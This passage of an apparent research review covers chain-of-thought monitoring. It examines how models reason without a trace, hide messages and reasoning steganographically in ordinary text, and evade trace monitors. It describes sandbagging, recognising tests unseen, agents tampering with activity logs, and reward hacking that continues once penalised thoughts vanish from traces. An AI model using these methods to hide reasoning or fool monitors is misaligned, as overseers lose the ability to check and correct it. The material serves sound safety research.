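The theory doesn't give this limit for a particular model, and a model may fall well short of what its layers allow. Tracking a coin through a list of "keep" and "flip" instructions is in TC⁰, so the model could do it in parallel. Schulz and colleagues found that frontier models almost solve ten such steps without a reasoning trace, but over 24 steps GPT-5.5 scored 46% without one, no better than guessing. The practical limit depends on which shortcuts the model has learned as well as on the number of layers.

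### Filler text and necessary text

Models can benefit from a trace made up entirely of meaningless filler tokens, according to a 2024 demonstration by Pfau and co-authors described in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025). Each token gives the layers another position to work at, which adds room for parallel work. It doesn't add consecutive steps, because filler is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result back to the first layer.

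The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a recent version of this experiment, which added a row of counting numbers to each question as filler and had Astra answer without a chain of thought (CoT). On competition maths, accuracy was 77.1% with no filler. It rose by 9.5 percentage points with 100 filler tokens and by 12.4 with 500, but 1,000 tokens brought no further gain. Accuracy barely changed on several other benchmarks, and on a set of numerical questions labelled "strategic scheming", ten filler tokens lowered it by about 14 points.

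A model might similarly use the time it spends writing a long, ordinary trace about file storage to try to work out what a test is measuring, without encoding anything in the words. Skaf and colleagues would call this internalised reasoning. An evaluator who noticed that the model did better with a long trace would therefore not have evidence of a code.

By Schulz's account, Emmons and co-authors (2025) distinguish text that a model needs in order to reach its result (chain of thought as computation) from text that it doesn't need and may have written to justify a result it already had (chain of thought as rationalisation). They found that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the text, but not reliably when they don't. A model usually wouldn't need to write down that the input is a test, but it might need to write out a long plan, depending on how much planning it can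 do without writing.

### How much GPT-6 Astra can do without a trace

The UK AI Security Institute has used maths problems to measure how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the institute's December 2026 findings, GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do the same only for problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

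In the abstract of the institute's own report, Taylor and colleagues give no figure in minutes, but they write that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Earlier accounts of the institute's work differ a little on the size of the change. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an estimate of 30 minutes, and OpenAI mentions an increase of about an order of magnitude, while a rise from 6 to 40 minutes is a little under sevenfold. I put little weight on the exact number, but the accounts agree that the increase was large.

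OpenAI's own tests support this. Astra could do far more than earlier models without a reasoning trace, even on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to write out intermediate steps in the answer itself.

This ability is difficult to express as a single length of time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The usual method fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, but this works badly when the model solves nearly everything. For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted value was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound.

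The post's main estimate assumes that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. This lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. One commenter objected that the range comes mainly from this assumption, and that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. The commenter would rather conclude that Astra has no well-defined time horizon without a trace. I find this convincing because the results vary so much between tasks. The post's usable estimates for single benchmarks range from about 15 seconds for KenKen number puzzles to 2.6 hours for monitoring another agent's actions.

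Counting dependent steps may be more informative. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal experiment with 24 prompts. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to answer them immediately. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions identified the city more and more indirectly.

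| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops (dependent steps) when some require fairly obscure facts, and Sol's at two or three. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But they are artificial, and the post says the hop counts in its charts may be off by one.

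Someone who knew all the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions that Astra often gets wrong. This seems hard to reconcile with 40-minute maths problems unless the time a person needs and the number of dependent steps measure different things. Students may spend much of their 40 minutes recalling methods and trying approaches that fail, and a model could perhaps do some of this in parallel. In the Danube question, by contrast, each answer is needed to look up the next one.

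The cause of the improvement is uncertain. The post on multi-hop reasoning suggests that Astra may benefit from looping, in which a token passes through some layers more than once, giving it several chances to retrieve a fact. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to answer without a trace rose together with its control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI is fairly confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control, but it is still investigating. Future models might have much less need to write down intermediate steps if their architecture sent results back to the lower layers without turning them into text, which Redwood Research calls opaque recurrence.

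Even four or five hops could be enough for a model to go from a suspicious detail in the prompt to a flag that this may be a test, then to a likely objective and a decision about how to respond. The post's author guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) takes zero to three hops and that escaping from the developer's control would take many, but admits to not knowing how such an escape would work.

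A long plan may also need less memory than its 50 bits suggest. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* points out that a model could repeat short stretches of unwritten planning throughout a long task. An agent that can see the results of its previous actions may only need to work out the next step each time, so it would never have to store the whole plan, in code or otherwise. This works for plans whose next step is fairly obvious from the current situation, but not for those that depend on an earlier calculation the agent can't repeat.

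### Safety arguments from what a trace leaves out

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz proposes one in which the developer has to show two things. First, the model can't do something dangerous without a reasoning trace, for instance because escaping from a server would take too many consecutive steps. Second, a monitor would catch the necessary reasoning if it appeared in a trace. If both are true and the monitor finds nothing, the model isn't carrying out the dangerous reasoning. The trace can still contain irrelevant or invented reasons, as long as the dangerous reasoning has to show up in it.

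This argument fails for the flag, because a model can recognise a test without writing a trace. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for Claude show that the absence of a mention may be weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. If *r* is again the share of tests that the model recognises and *v* is the share in which it says so, the probability that it recognised a test its trace doesn't mention is (*r* − *v*)/(1 − *v*), ignoring false alarms. If we take the models' answers to follow-up questions at face value, a trace without a mention lowers the probability of recognition from 12.5% to 1.7% for Opus 4.5, but only from 45.5% to 44.2% for Opus 4.6.

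Whether unwritten recognition of a test matters depends on what the developer uses the traces for. In a control safety case, the monitor watches the model in real use and stops it if it starts to reason about, for example, copying itself to another server. Unwritten recognition does no harm there on its own. In a trustworthiness safety case, the developer tests the model before release and treats the absence of bad intentions in its traces as evidence that it will behave well later. Unwritten recognition undermines that evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

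The argument can still work for a long plan, but only if the developer measures the no-trace baseline correctly. According to Schulz, the baseline will be too high if the model works through the problem in the visible answer instead of the trace. It will be too low if the test leaves out filler text that would help the model in real use, or if the model deliberately underperforms. The developer also has to measure the baseline again for every new model, since Astra may not need a trace for a task where GPT-5.6 Sol did.

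OpenAI reasons in a similar way about Astra. It found no sign that the model can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no trace. Some of those tasks are still important. Astra could sandbag when instructed to, without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. But in a test of sabotage, almost no attempts got past a sensitive monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its trace. Sandbagging is harder to catch because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake, while sabotage involves actions that a monitor can inspect. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

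Sandbagging could also distort the measurement the argument depends on. If a model recognised the no-trace test and did badly on purpose, the developer would conclude that it needs a trace for tasks it can do without one. The model could sandbag without a trace, because recognising a test and giving a wrong answer may take only a few steps.

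## How well current models hide messages and reasoning in ordinary text

The absence of dangerous reasoning from a trace can't support a safety argument if the model can do that reasoning inside text about something harmless. Schulz and colleagues measured how easily models learn to do this, compared with hiding messages and encoding their reasoning. They tried to elicit each ability with instructions and examples in the prompt, with reinforcement learning, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples.

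### An ordinary answer with a hidden computation

Each trial combines an ordinary request with an unrelated computation. The request might be a real user's question to a chatbot or an algebra word problem. The computation takes several steps, such as keeping the remainder of a running total or following the ball in a shell game. The model uses a given encoding scheme to record the result of each step in the surface features of its answer. Most of the schemes use features like formatting or spacing, which don't change the words' meaning and so suit almost any text. The model ends with a line giving the final result of the computation, which the researchers remove before a monitor reads the answer.

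Tests of hidden messaging don't require the model to compute anything through the hidden message. In tests of encoded reasoning, the model writes each step as a code word, but it isn't also given an ordinary request to answer.

The researchers switched off the model's reasoning trace and had it hide its reasoning steps in its visible answer. Models have limited control over what they write in a trace, so a failure to hide the steps there might have reflected that limited control rather than an inability to reason in hidden form.

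The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rates from 1 to 10 how strongly an answer seems to contain something that doesn't serve the request. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5. Answers that openly began with the values, as digits or as unrelated words, averaged between 8.7 and 9.9, so counting answers rated 3 or lower as covert separates the two groups well. However, a low rating only means that a capable reader who doesn't know the scheme finds nothing out of place. The ratings may also depend on the monitor's instructions. For one formatting scheme, 91% of answers were rated 3 or lower under the basic instructions, but only 64% were under instructions that mentioned hidden information, although the second test also used different texts.

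Schulz and colleagues report encoding accuracy, the share of intermediate results that they can decode correctly from the answer, and answer accuracy, the share of trials in which the final result is right. Even if both are high, the model may have done the whole computation internally and written down the steps without using them. The researchers therefore compare answer accuracy with a no-trace baseline, the model's accuracy when it has to give the result immediately. If a model gets 70% of results right both with and without hidden text, the hidden text didn't improve its answers, even if the encoded steps were correct.

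This comparison works only if the computation is too long for the model to do internally, because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve.

### What models do when asked

The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of a scheme and two worked examples. The hidden computation had ten steps. The researchers left out Claude models, which often refused to hide either messages or reasoning.

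Several models could hide messages accurately without alerting the monitor. With one formatting scheme, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the values correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values, and its average suspicion rating was 1.2.

When the models had to compute the values as well as hide them, almost no combination of model and scheme was both accurate and covert. Models recorded the first few values correctly and the rest no better than chance, whereas in messaging their accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps internally and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. To get further, a model would have to read back its own hidden values and compute the next ones from them.

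The results for the shell game support this. No model did better with hidden text than without any text. GPT-5.5 improved when it could write undisguised code words, so it could continue a calculation from a code. It needed a few examples to learn this, but giving it up to five examples did not help it do the same inside an ordinary answer.

One apparent exception came on an easier task, where the model only had to track whether something was on or off. With one scheme, GPT-5.5 gave the right result in all 49 of its covert answers, compared with 45 out of 50 without any text (p = 0.023). But the researchers tested many combinations, so a few such differences would be expected by chance, and the 90% baseline left little room for improvement.

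### Training with rewards

Prompting may miss abilities that a model could acquire with practice. Schulz and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with a five-step version of the on/off task. In the messaging and hidden-reasoning runs, each answer earned the reward

*R* = 0.1*f* + *a* × [1 − 0.1(*s* − 1)]

where *f* is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 if not, *a* is the encoding accuracy, and *s* is the monitor's suspicion rating. A perfectly encoded answer in the right format earns 1.1 if its rating is 1, 0.8 if its rating is 4, and only 0.2 if its rating is 10. The model therefore gains most by encoding every value correctly without looking odd.

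The model learned encoded reasoning, which had no monitor, almost immediately, and messaging within about a hundred training steps. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on both. On steganographic reasoning, its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. The final model recorded the first value correctly but was near chance from the third value on. A model that always got the first two of five values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. So the training seems to have taught the model only to hide what it could already work out internally.

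The penalty for looking suspicious doesn't explain the plateau, because the messaging task had the same penalty. The model did learn to look innocuous, as its average suspicion rating fell from 6.2 to 1.0.

The researchers' scheme may not have suited the model, so they repeated the training with schemes the model designed itself. A fresh copy of the model decoded the answers using the original model's description of the scheme. Messaging reached 99% within 140 steps. Steganographic reasoning reached between 54% and 59% by step 100 and was still in that range at the last evaluation (step 280).

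### Training on worked examples

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model produces it at least occasionally, so a failure may mean only that the model never produced it. Supervised fine-tuning removes this obstacle by training the model on thousands of answers with the correct values encoded in them.

Schulz and colleagues trained six models, with between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters, to record at least 95% of the hidden values correctly. The table gives the number of training steps this took or, for runs that never reached 95%, the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the remainder task and 20% on the shell game.

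| Model | Remainder: messaging | Remainder: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 (50%) |
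| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven combinations, and it took them 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps to learn. Size alone did not consistently hold any model back. Inkling-Small learned both tasks fairly quickly, while the much larger Inkling was still near chance on the remainder task when its run ended.

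The five failures are weaker evidence than the six successes. The researchers stopped most of the unsuccessful runs at about ten times the messaging budget, and stopped the runs of Inkling and of Qwen on the shell game at only twice that budget. Qwen needed twenty times the messaging budget to learn the remainder task, so that run would also have counted as a failure if they had stopped it at ten times.

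Its progress was also uneven. It first got all nine hidden values right in a test answer at step 4,300. The share of answers with all nine right stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then rose past 90% within about 900 more steps. A test at step 9,000 would have found almost no complete hidden calculations, though the model was close to doing them reliably.

### A packing task full of arbitrary choices

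Models learned to reason in hidden form under all three methods with one kind of ordinary request, a knapsack problem. In this problem, the model has to choose items with different weights and values to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try several more or less random packings and keep the best. Since it doesn't matter which packings the model tries, it can use these choices to record the hidden values.

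With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 followed the on/off task through 24 steps and recorded every step correctly. It gave the right final result in 92% of trials, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing any text first and 50% for guessing. None of the other eight models did this. Most fell to chance accuracy within the first few steps, and the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did so by about step 12.

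The gap between 92% and 46% makes it very unlikely that GPT-5.5 did the whole computation without the answer text. But it does not prove that the model used the hidden values. Filler text can also help, and the researchers did not compare the packing answers with equally long answers that recorded nothing, so the model might have worked out each state from the original instructions as it wrote.

Reinforcement learning also worked much better here. When the reward depended on each hidden value, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's encoding accuracy on a nine-step version rose from chance to 100% within about 20 training steps, and its answers became less suspicious.

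A real training process wouldn't reward a model for each correct hidden step, because nobody would be checking them. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a reward that depended only on the final result and the monitor's rating. The small Qwen model stayed at chance for all 40 training steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% correct results by step 30, and its hidden values became fully accurate at the same time. It had learned to use the hidden record because this helped it get the result right.

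This is the study's most worrying result for people who rely on traces, but the model had a good deal of help because the prompt described the encoding scheme. The answers also weren't covert by the researchers' own standard. Suspicion averaged 5.2 and was still around 4 at the end, above the cut-off of 3. It was falling when the researchers stopped the run, so longer training might have made the answers less conspicuous.

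Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is usually hard because the model has to do too much in one forward pass. In messaging, the model encodes a given value while writing an ordinary answer. In encoded reasoning, it decodes the previous value, computes the next one and encodes that, but doesn't have to write an ordinary answer. Steganographic reasoning requires all of this at once. The packing task is easier because the hidden values sit in choices that need no thought, so at those points the model is effectively doing encoded reasoning.

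The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis. It fits their results, but they didn't design the experiments to test it. One test would be to vary how much thought the ordinary task needs at the points that carry hidden values. If the hypothesis is right, hidden reasoning should become less accurate as the choices at those points require more thought.

### Changing a hidden value

Changing one of a model's hidden values tests more directly whether the model reads them. The researchers took an answer the model had written, replaced one hidden value with a wrong one, cut the answer off there and had the model continue. They call this error injection.

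In the earlier example, the running totals of 4, 7 and 2 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 1 when divided by 3. Suppose the researchers change the first remainder from 1 to 2. If the model uses its written record, it will add 7 to 2 and get a remainder of 0, then add 2 and get a remainder of 2. If it recalculates from the original numbers instead, it will still write 2 and 1. Values that fit neither sequence suggest that the change disrupted the calculation.

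The two models that had learned the packing task through reinforcement learning carried the error forward in 84% and 71% of later values. This is good evidence that they were using what they had written.

After Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's long supervised training on the remainder task, the researchers tested how errors in its recorded values affected later ones. When they changed one of the first four values, between 2.5% and 45% of the later values followed the error, compared with 80% to 95% when they changed a later one. The model could apparently recalculate three or four steps internally and relied on its record after that. Models managed about the same number of steps in the experiments where they failed to learn hidden reasoning.

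The other models gave less clear results. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct sequence more often (43%) than it followed the error (28%) on the remainder task. Inkling-Small followed the error in 53% of later values and returned to the correct sequence in 24%. Both had learned to record the values accurately, so measuring encoding accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

An answer with a planted error is also unlike what the model would normally write. Planting an error shows which source the model follows when its record and its internal calculation disagree, but perhaps not how much it uses the record when they agree. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive.

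### Harder problems and a comparison with filler text

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used more varied hidden problems: arithmetic, equations and mazes. Karpov set the difficulty separately for each model, aiming for a level at which it solved about 90% of the problems with ordinary written reasoning and about 30% without. Karpov then kept only the problems that the model solved with reasoning and failed without, because hidden reasoning should be most useful on these.

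The models then had to answer an unrelated question while hiding their reasoning in the first letters of their sentences. For comparison, they also attempted the same problems after writing 400 full stops. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote the full stops first.

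Karpov ran 50 trials for each of 18 combinations of model and problem type. The success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most combinations. Models usually alerted the monitor when they solved the hidden problem, and most attempts that escaped detection had failed to solve it.

A paired comparison looks only at problems that a model solved with one method and not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with the full stops and none only with covert hidden text. GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 only with the full stops and 11 only with hidden text. That difference could easily be chance, so GPT-5.4-mini showed no advantage from hidden text, but not a clear disadvantage either.

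Some of these models may have failed because they were unwilling or misunderstood the task, rather than because they were unable to do it. Karpov reports that some refused, some ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, and some wrote text that decoded to nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused even to encode a given message, so Karpov left it out of the main experiment.

*NEST* gave 34 models a counting test, which is essentially messaging because the model hides a simple sequence of numbers in an ordinary answer. Only five of the models took part in the reasoning comparison. In the counting test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the shortest sequences. When it had to hide four digits, it got 92% of the numbers right, and it got every number right in 54% of trials. It got 79% of the numbers right at eight digits and only 12% at 50 digits.

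When every number had a single digit, Opus 4.5 hid all eight correctly in every trial. The numbers were evenly spaced, so they could hardly be anything but a run such as 1 to 8. The result therefore shows that the model can follow a code carefully while writing sensible sentences, but not that it can hide an arbitrary message of the same length. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed only about one in a hundred of these answers.

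Accuracy averaged over all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. Newer GPT models often refused, and GPT-4.1 did better than the GPT-5 models. A low score in such a test may therefore reflect a developer's safety training more than the model's ability.

### Reasoning in cipher

According to Karpov, Guo, Sleight and Roger tested ten models on 28 ciphers in 2025. They found strong evidence that models lose accuracy when they reason in anything but trivial ciphers. The models didn't have to make the text look innocuous, so the study tested encoded reasoning rather than steganography.

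By contrast, Schulz and colleagues' models learned encoded reasoning very quickly, probably because their code had to express much less. Each step in the shell game has only five possible results, so five code words are enough. A cipher for ordinary reasoning has to express anything the model might write, including steps that nobody anticipated. A model that can use code words to follow a ball under five cups may still be unable to use them to weigh options or revise a plan.

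### An early positive result

Before these studies, Zolkowski and co-authors (2025) reported a possible early sign of hidden reasoning. They had GPT-4.5 track an orientation through a series of moves while it answered an unrelated question. Its accuracy was 72.1% without encoding and about 75.5% when the prompt told it to hide the steps in either first letters or word counts.

Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain with seven models of similar ability, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. They noticed that the encoding instructions explained the tracking task more fully than the baseline instructions did. When they added the fuller explanation to the baseline instructions without asking for encoding, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models.

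Against this fairer baseline, word counts helped none of the models. First letters helped two, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-235B, by 3.7 and 5.3 percentage points in a larger follow-up. This gain was real but doesn't seem to have come from hidden reasoning, because the first letters matched the correct steps no more often than chance, and answers with more accurate hidden steps were no more likely to be correct.

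The extra length didn't explain the gain either, at least in the case the researchers tested. Qwen3-235B did no better on the longest sequences when it wrote an ordinary answer before giving its result. The researchers' best guess is that trying to encode one step per sentence made the models work through the moves one at a time, even though the encoding failed. They have not tested this, and results from other models can't establish what happened in GPT-4.5. Still, the original gain of about three and a half points is no longer good evidence of hidden reasoning.

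### Looking for the ability through what a model learns

All the tests so far prompt or train a model to hide its reasoning. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a December 2026 paper by Shiromani and three co-authors, proposed an indirect method. In transfer learning, training on one task affects how well or how quickly a model learns another. A model that can already reason in hidden form should presumably learn a new encoding scheme faster than one that has to acquire the whole skill.

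Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 training steps to learn steganographic messaging and 10,200 to learn steganographic reasoning on the same task. If a future version learned both in about 500 steps, evaluators would have reason to suspect that it already had some of the reasoning skill before training.

Such a method might also work on a model that refuses to demonstrate the ability or deliberately underperforms, because its learning speed may be harder for it to control than its writing. This is speculative. A skill tied to one kind of text, such as lists of packings, might not speed up learning on another, so a model that learns slowly could still have a dangerous ability. Evaluators would also need permission to train the model, which outside researchers rarely have for the most capable models.

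### Hiding a flag and hiding a plan

An agent that wanted to record that it is being tested would only need to hide a message, not its reasoning, and models can easily do this when asked. Even in the failed attempts at hidden reasoning, the models worked out the first few values themselves and hid them in innocuous text. A guess at what the test measures would take a few more bits, which also seems feasible. Karpov cites earlier experiments in which prompted models hid messages of up to about 4.6 bits, and others that reached 32 bits when the sender and receiver had coordinated beforehand.

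However, in the experiments on text, the model receives an encoding scheme or is asked to design one, and whoever decodes the text has a description of it. This makes it easy to share a code. An agent that spontaneously hid its recognition that it was being evaluated would have to settle on a code without writing it down, and then respond to it correctly later.

An experiment with images suggests that models may not always need to agree on a code beforehand. According to Clubic's *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* (2026), Bryan Chan and three other researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short sentences in ordinary-looking images, without telling it how. A second Fable session, shown only a screenshot of each image, recovered 39 of the sentences, and GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. Both knew that the images might contain messages, and the second Fable session wrote programs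 to measure the objects in them.

Nobody knows whether this would work as well in a few sentences of a reasoning trace, which have far fewer features to measure. It would also be of limited use for avoiding detection. If a fresh copy of the model can work out the code, a monitor of similar ability probably can too, as long as someone tells it to look.

A model would need steganographic reasoning to hide a plan that it can't work out internally. In ordinary prose, models fail at this after a few steps unless they have had extensive training. But much of an agent's work involves other kinds of choices. The agent on the shared drive has to choose the order in which to open files and names for its temporary folders, and these choices may be as arbitrary as the packings in a knapsack problem. Schulz and colleagues give the example of variable names in code and recommend that monitors examine such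 choices closely.

Even there, GPT-5.5 only tracked a single on/off value, using a fixed rule that the prompt spelled out. Planning to mislead an evaluator would involve several pieces of information and decisions with no fixed rule, and the cipher results suggest that this would be much harder to do in encoded text.

In some ways, these experiments overstate the danger. The researchers asked or trained the models to hide their reasoning, gave them simple computations, and often rewarded each correct hidden value. The results don't show that a model would start hiding its reasoning without being asked or trained to. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

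In other ways, the experiments may understate models' ability. The researchers could afford reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models, and did most of their supervised training on small ones. They tested frontier models only with prompts, the weakest of the three methods. On the packing task, GPT-5.5 and the larger Qwen model succeeded where others failed, so capability seems to help, though Inkling's result shows that size alone doesn't guarantee success.

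Neither study of hidden reasoning included GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning than the models they tested. Astra could perhaps work out a longer plan internally and then hide only the result in its text, so it would need to encode a message but not the reasoning behind it. Whether any model could do this in its trace, and not just in its visible answer, also depends on how much it can control the trace's wording.

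## What instructions and training do to the wording of reasoning

To put a coded note in its trace, a model has to control the wording of the trace while it works on something else. Researchers can measure this control by telling a model how its reasoning should look and checking whether it complies.

### Following instructions about the trace

In March 2026, Chen and co-authors, from OpenAI and three universities, published a benchmark called CoT-Control. It adds an instruction about the reasoning to questions from existing test sets, such as MMLU-Pro and SWE-Bench Verified. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its trace. In other cases, the model has to change its writing style or insert particular phrases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may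 lie to appear safe in tests*. The controllability score is the share of traces in which the model followed the instruction.

The Decoder reports that most models scored below 10%, with a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Business Standard also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models but puts the highest score at about 15.4%. The two accounts may draw on different versions of the results, so the top of the range is uncertain. When similar instructions applied to the visible answer, the models complied in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases, so they seem to have understood this kind of instruction but had trouble applying it to their reasoning.

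In one trace, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. Stronger models also tended to mention that they had to follow a constraint, even when instructed not to. A monitor could easily spot such remarks. A model trying to hide that it had recognized a test might reveal this by writing "I shouldn't mention that this looks like an evaluation".

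Larger open-weight models had more control over their traces than smaller ones. Control fell as traces got longer and questions got harder. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. This may be because such training rewards the answer and gives the model no reason to keep following instructions about the reasoning. Chen and co-authors don't know why control is so low.

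Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by up to four percentage points, and telling it that it was in an evaluation usually raised the score most. This suggests that a model that recognises a test may be slightly better at hiding that it has recognised it. But the effect was small, and the models may have tried harder to comply because they were told they were being monitored or tested.

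The benchmark measures a skill related to hiding a code, but not the same one. A model that keeps the word "test" out of its trace has left out its recognition of the test, but hasn't encoded it. To encode it, the model would have to vary its phrasing according to whether it believes it is being tested, without being told to. Chen and co-authors acknowledge that their method is a proxy, and that a better evaluation would use models that pursue bad goals of their own. They also didn't try training models for greater control.

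### Newer models have more control

OpenAI first published a controllability score with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model controlled 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These low scores were reassuring, but later models scored much higher. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.4 figure isn't directly comparable, because 10,000 characters of English are roughly 2,500 tokens and longer traces are harder to control. But OpenAI measured the three later models on traces of the same length, and the score rose about 36-fold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-6 Astra.

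The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to ifeng.com, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when their traces ran to tens of thousands of words.

Length probably matters because every sentence is another chance to mention the forbidden content. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of mentioning it in each 100 words, regardless of what it has written so far. It would avoid any mention in about 90% of 1,000-word traces, but in only about 5% of 30,000-word traces. If the chance per 100 words were 0.1%, it would avoid any mention in 74% of the longer traces. So a model could perhaps avoid mentioning a test throughout a long trace if few points in the task prompted the thought.

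The institute's finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and its report gives no figures on how often models leave things out in real use. Some evidence suggests that they often don't. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, a clear case of evading oversight, but their reasoning remained transparent while they did.

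When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning, only commands to software tools. A monitor that reads traces has no reasoning to check in such a run, but it can detect that the reasoning is missing, whereas a trace with a coded note would look normal.

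### How a penalty can remove the thought but not the behaviour

Unlike an instruction, which affects only the current trace, training affects all of a model's later traces. Developers have several reasons to train on traces. Skaf and colleagues point out that companies show reasoning to users, who may prefer it to be pleasant to read, and that DeepSeek has rewarded coherent reasoning in training. A developer might also penalise bad intentions in a trace, hoping that this will stop the bad behaviour too.

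In 2025, Baker and co-authors penalised a model's thoughts about reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in a task to earn a high reward without doing what the developer intended. The thoughts disappeared from the traces, but the hacking continued.

In a made-up example, a model has to repair a program, and a sloppy automatic check accepts some fake repairs. These fakes always pass, while an honest attempt passes half the time. The developer subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever the trace mentions faking the repair.

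| What the model does | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes the repair and writes that it is doing so | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fakes the repair and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model at first mentions its plan almost every time it fakes a repair. These attempts get lower rewards than honest ones, so faking becomes rarer and the penalty seems to work. But if the model occasionally fakes a repair without mentioning it, those attempts get the highest rewards. They become more common with each round of training, until the model fakes most repairs and its traces no longer mention it.

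This requires the model to be able to fake a repair without writing about it. If faking one took a long calculation, the model would have to stop faking repairs or find wording that the monitor doesn't recognise. The hacks that Baker and co-authors studied don't seem to have needed written reasoning, according to a footnote in the post *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*. The model could therefore stop mentioning the hacks and still carry them out, without having to encode its reasoning. Skaf and colleagues likewise note that nobody had shown that these cleaned-up traces contained hidden information.

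Recognising a test takes little or no written reasoning, so a model penalised for mentioning it would probably stop writing "this is a test" but continue to act on the recognition. Training would lead the model to write this information in code only if the model did worse without writing it down.

### What models write instead of forbidden words

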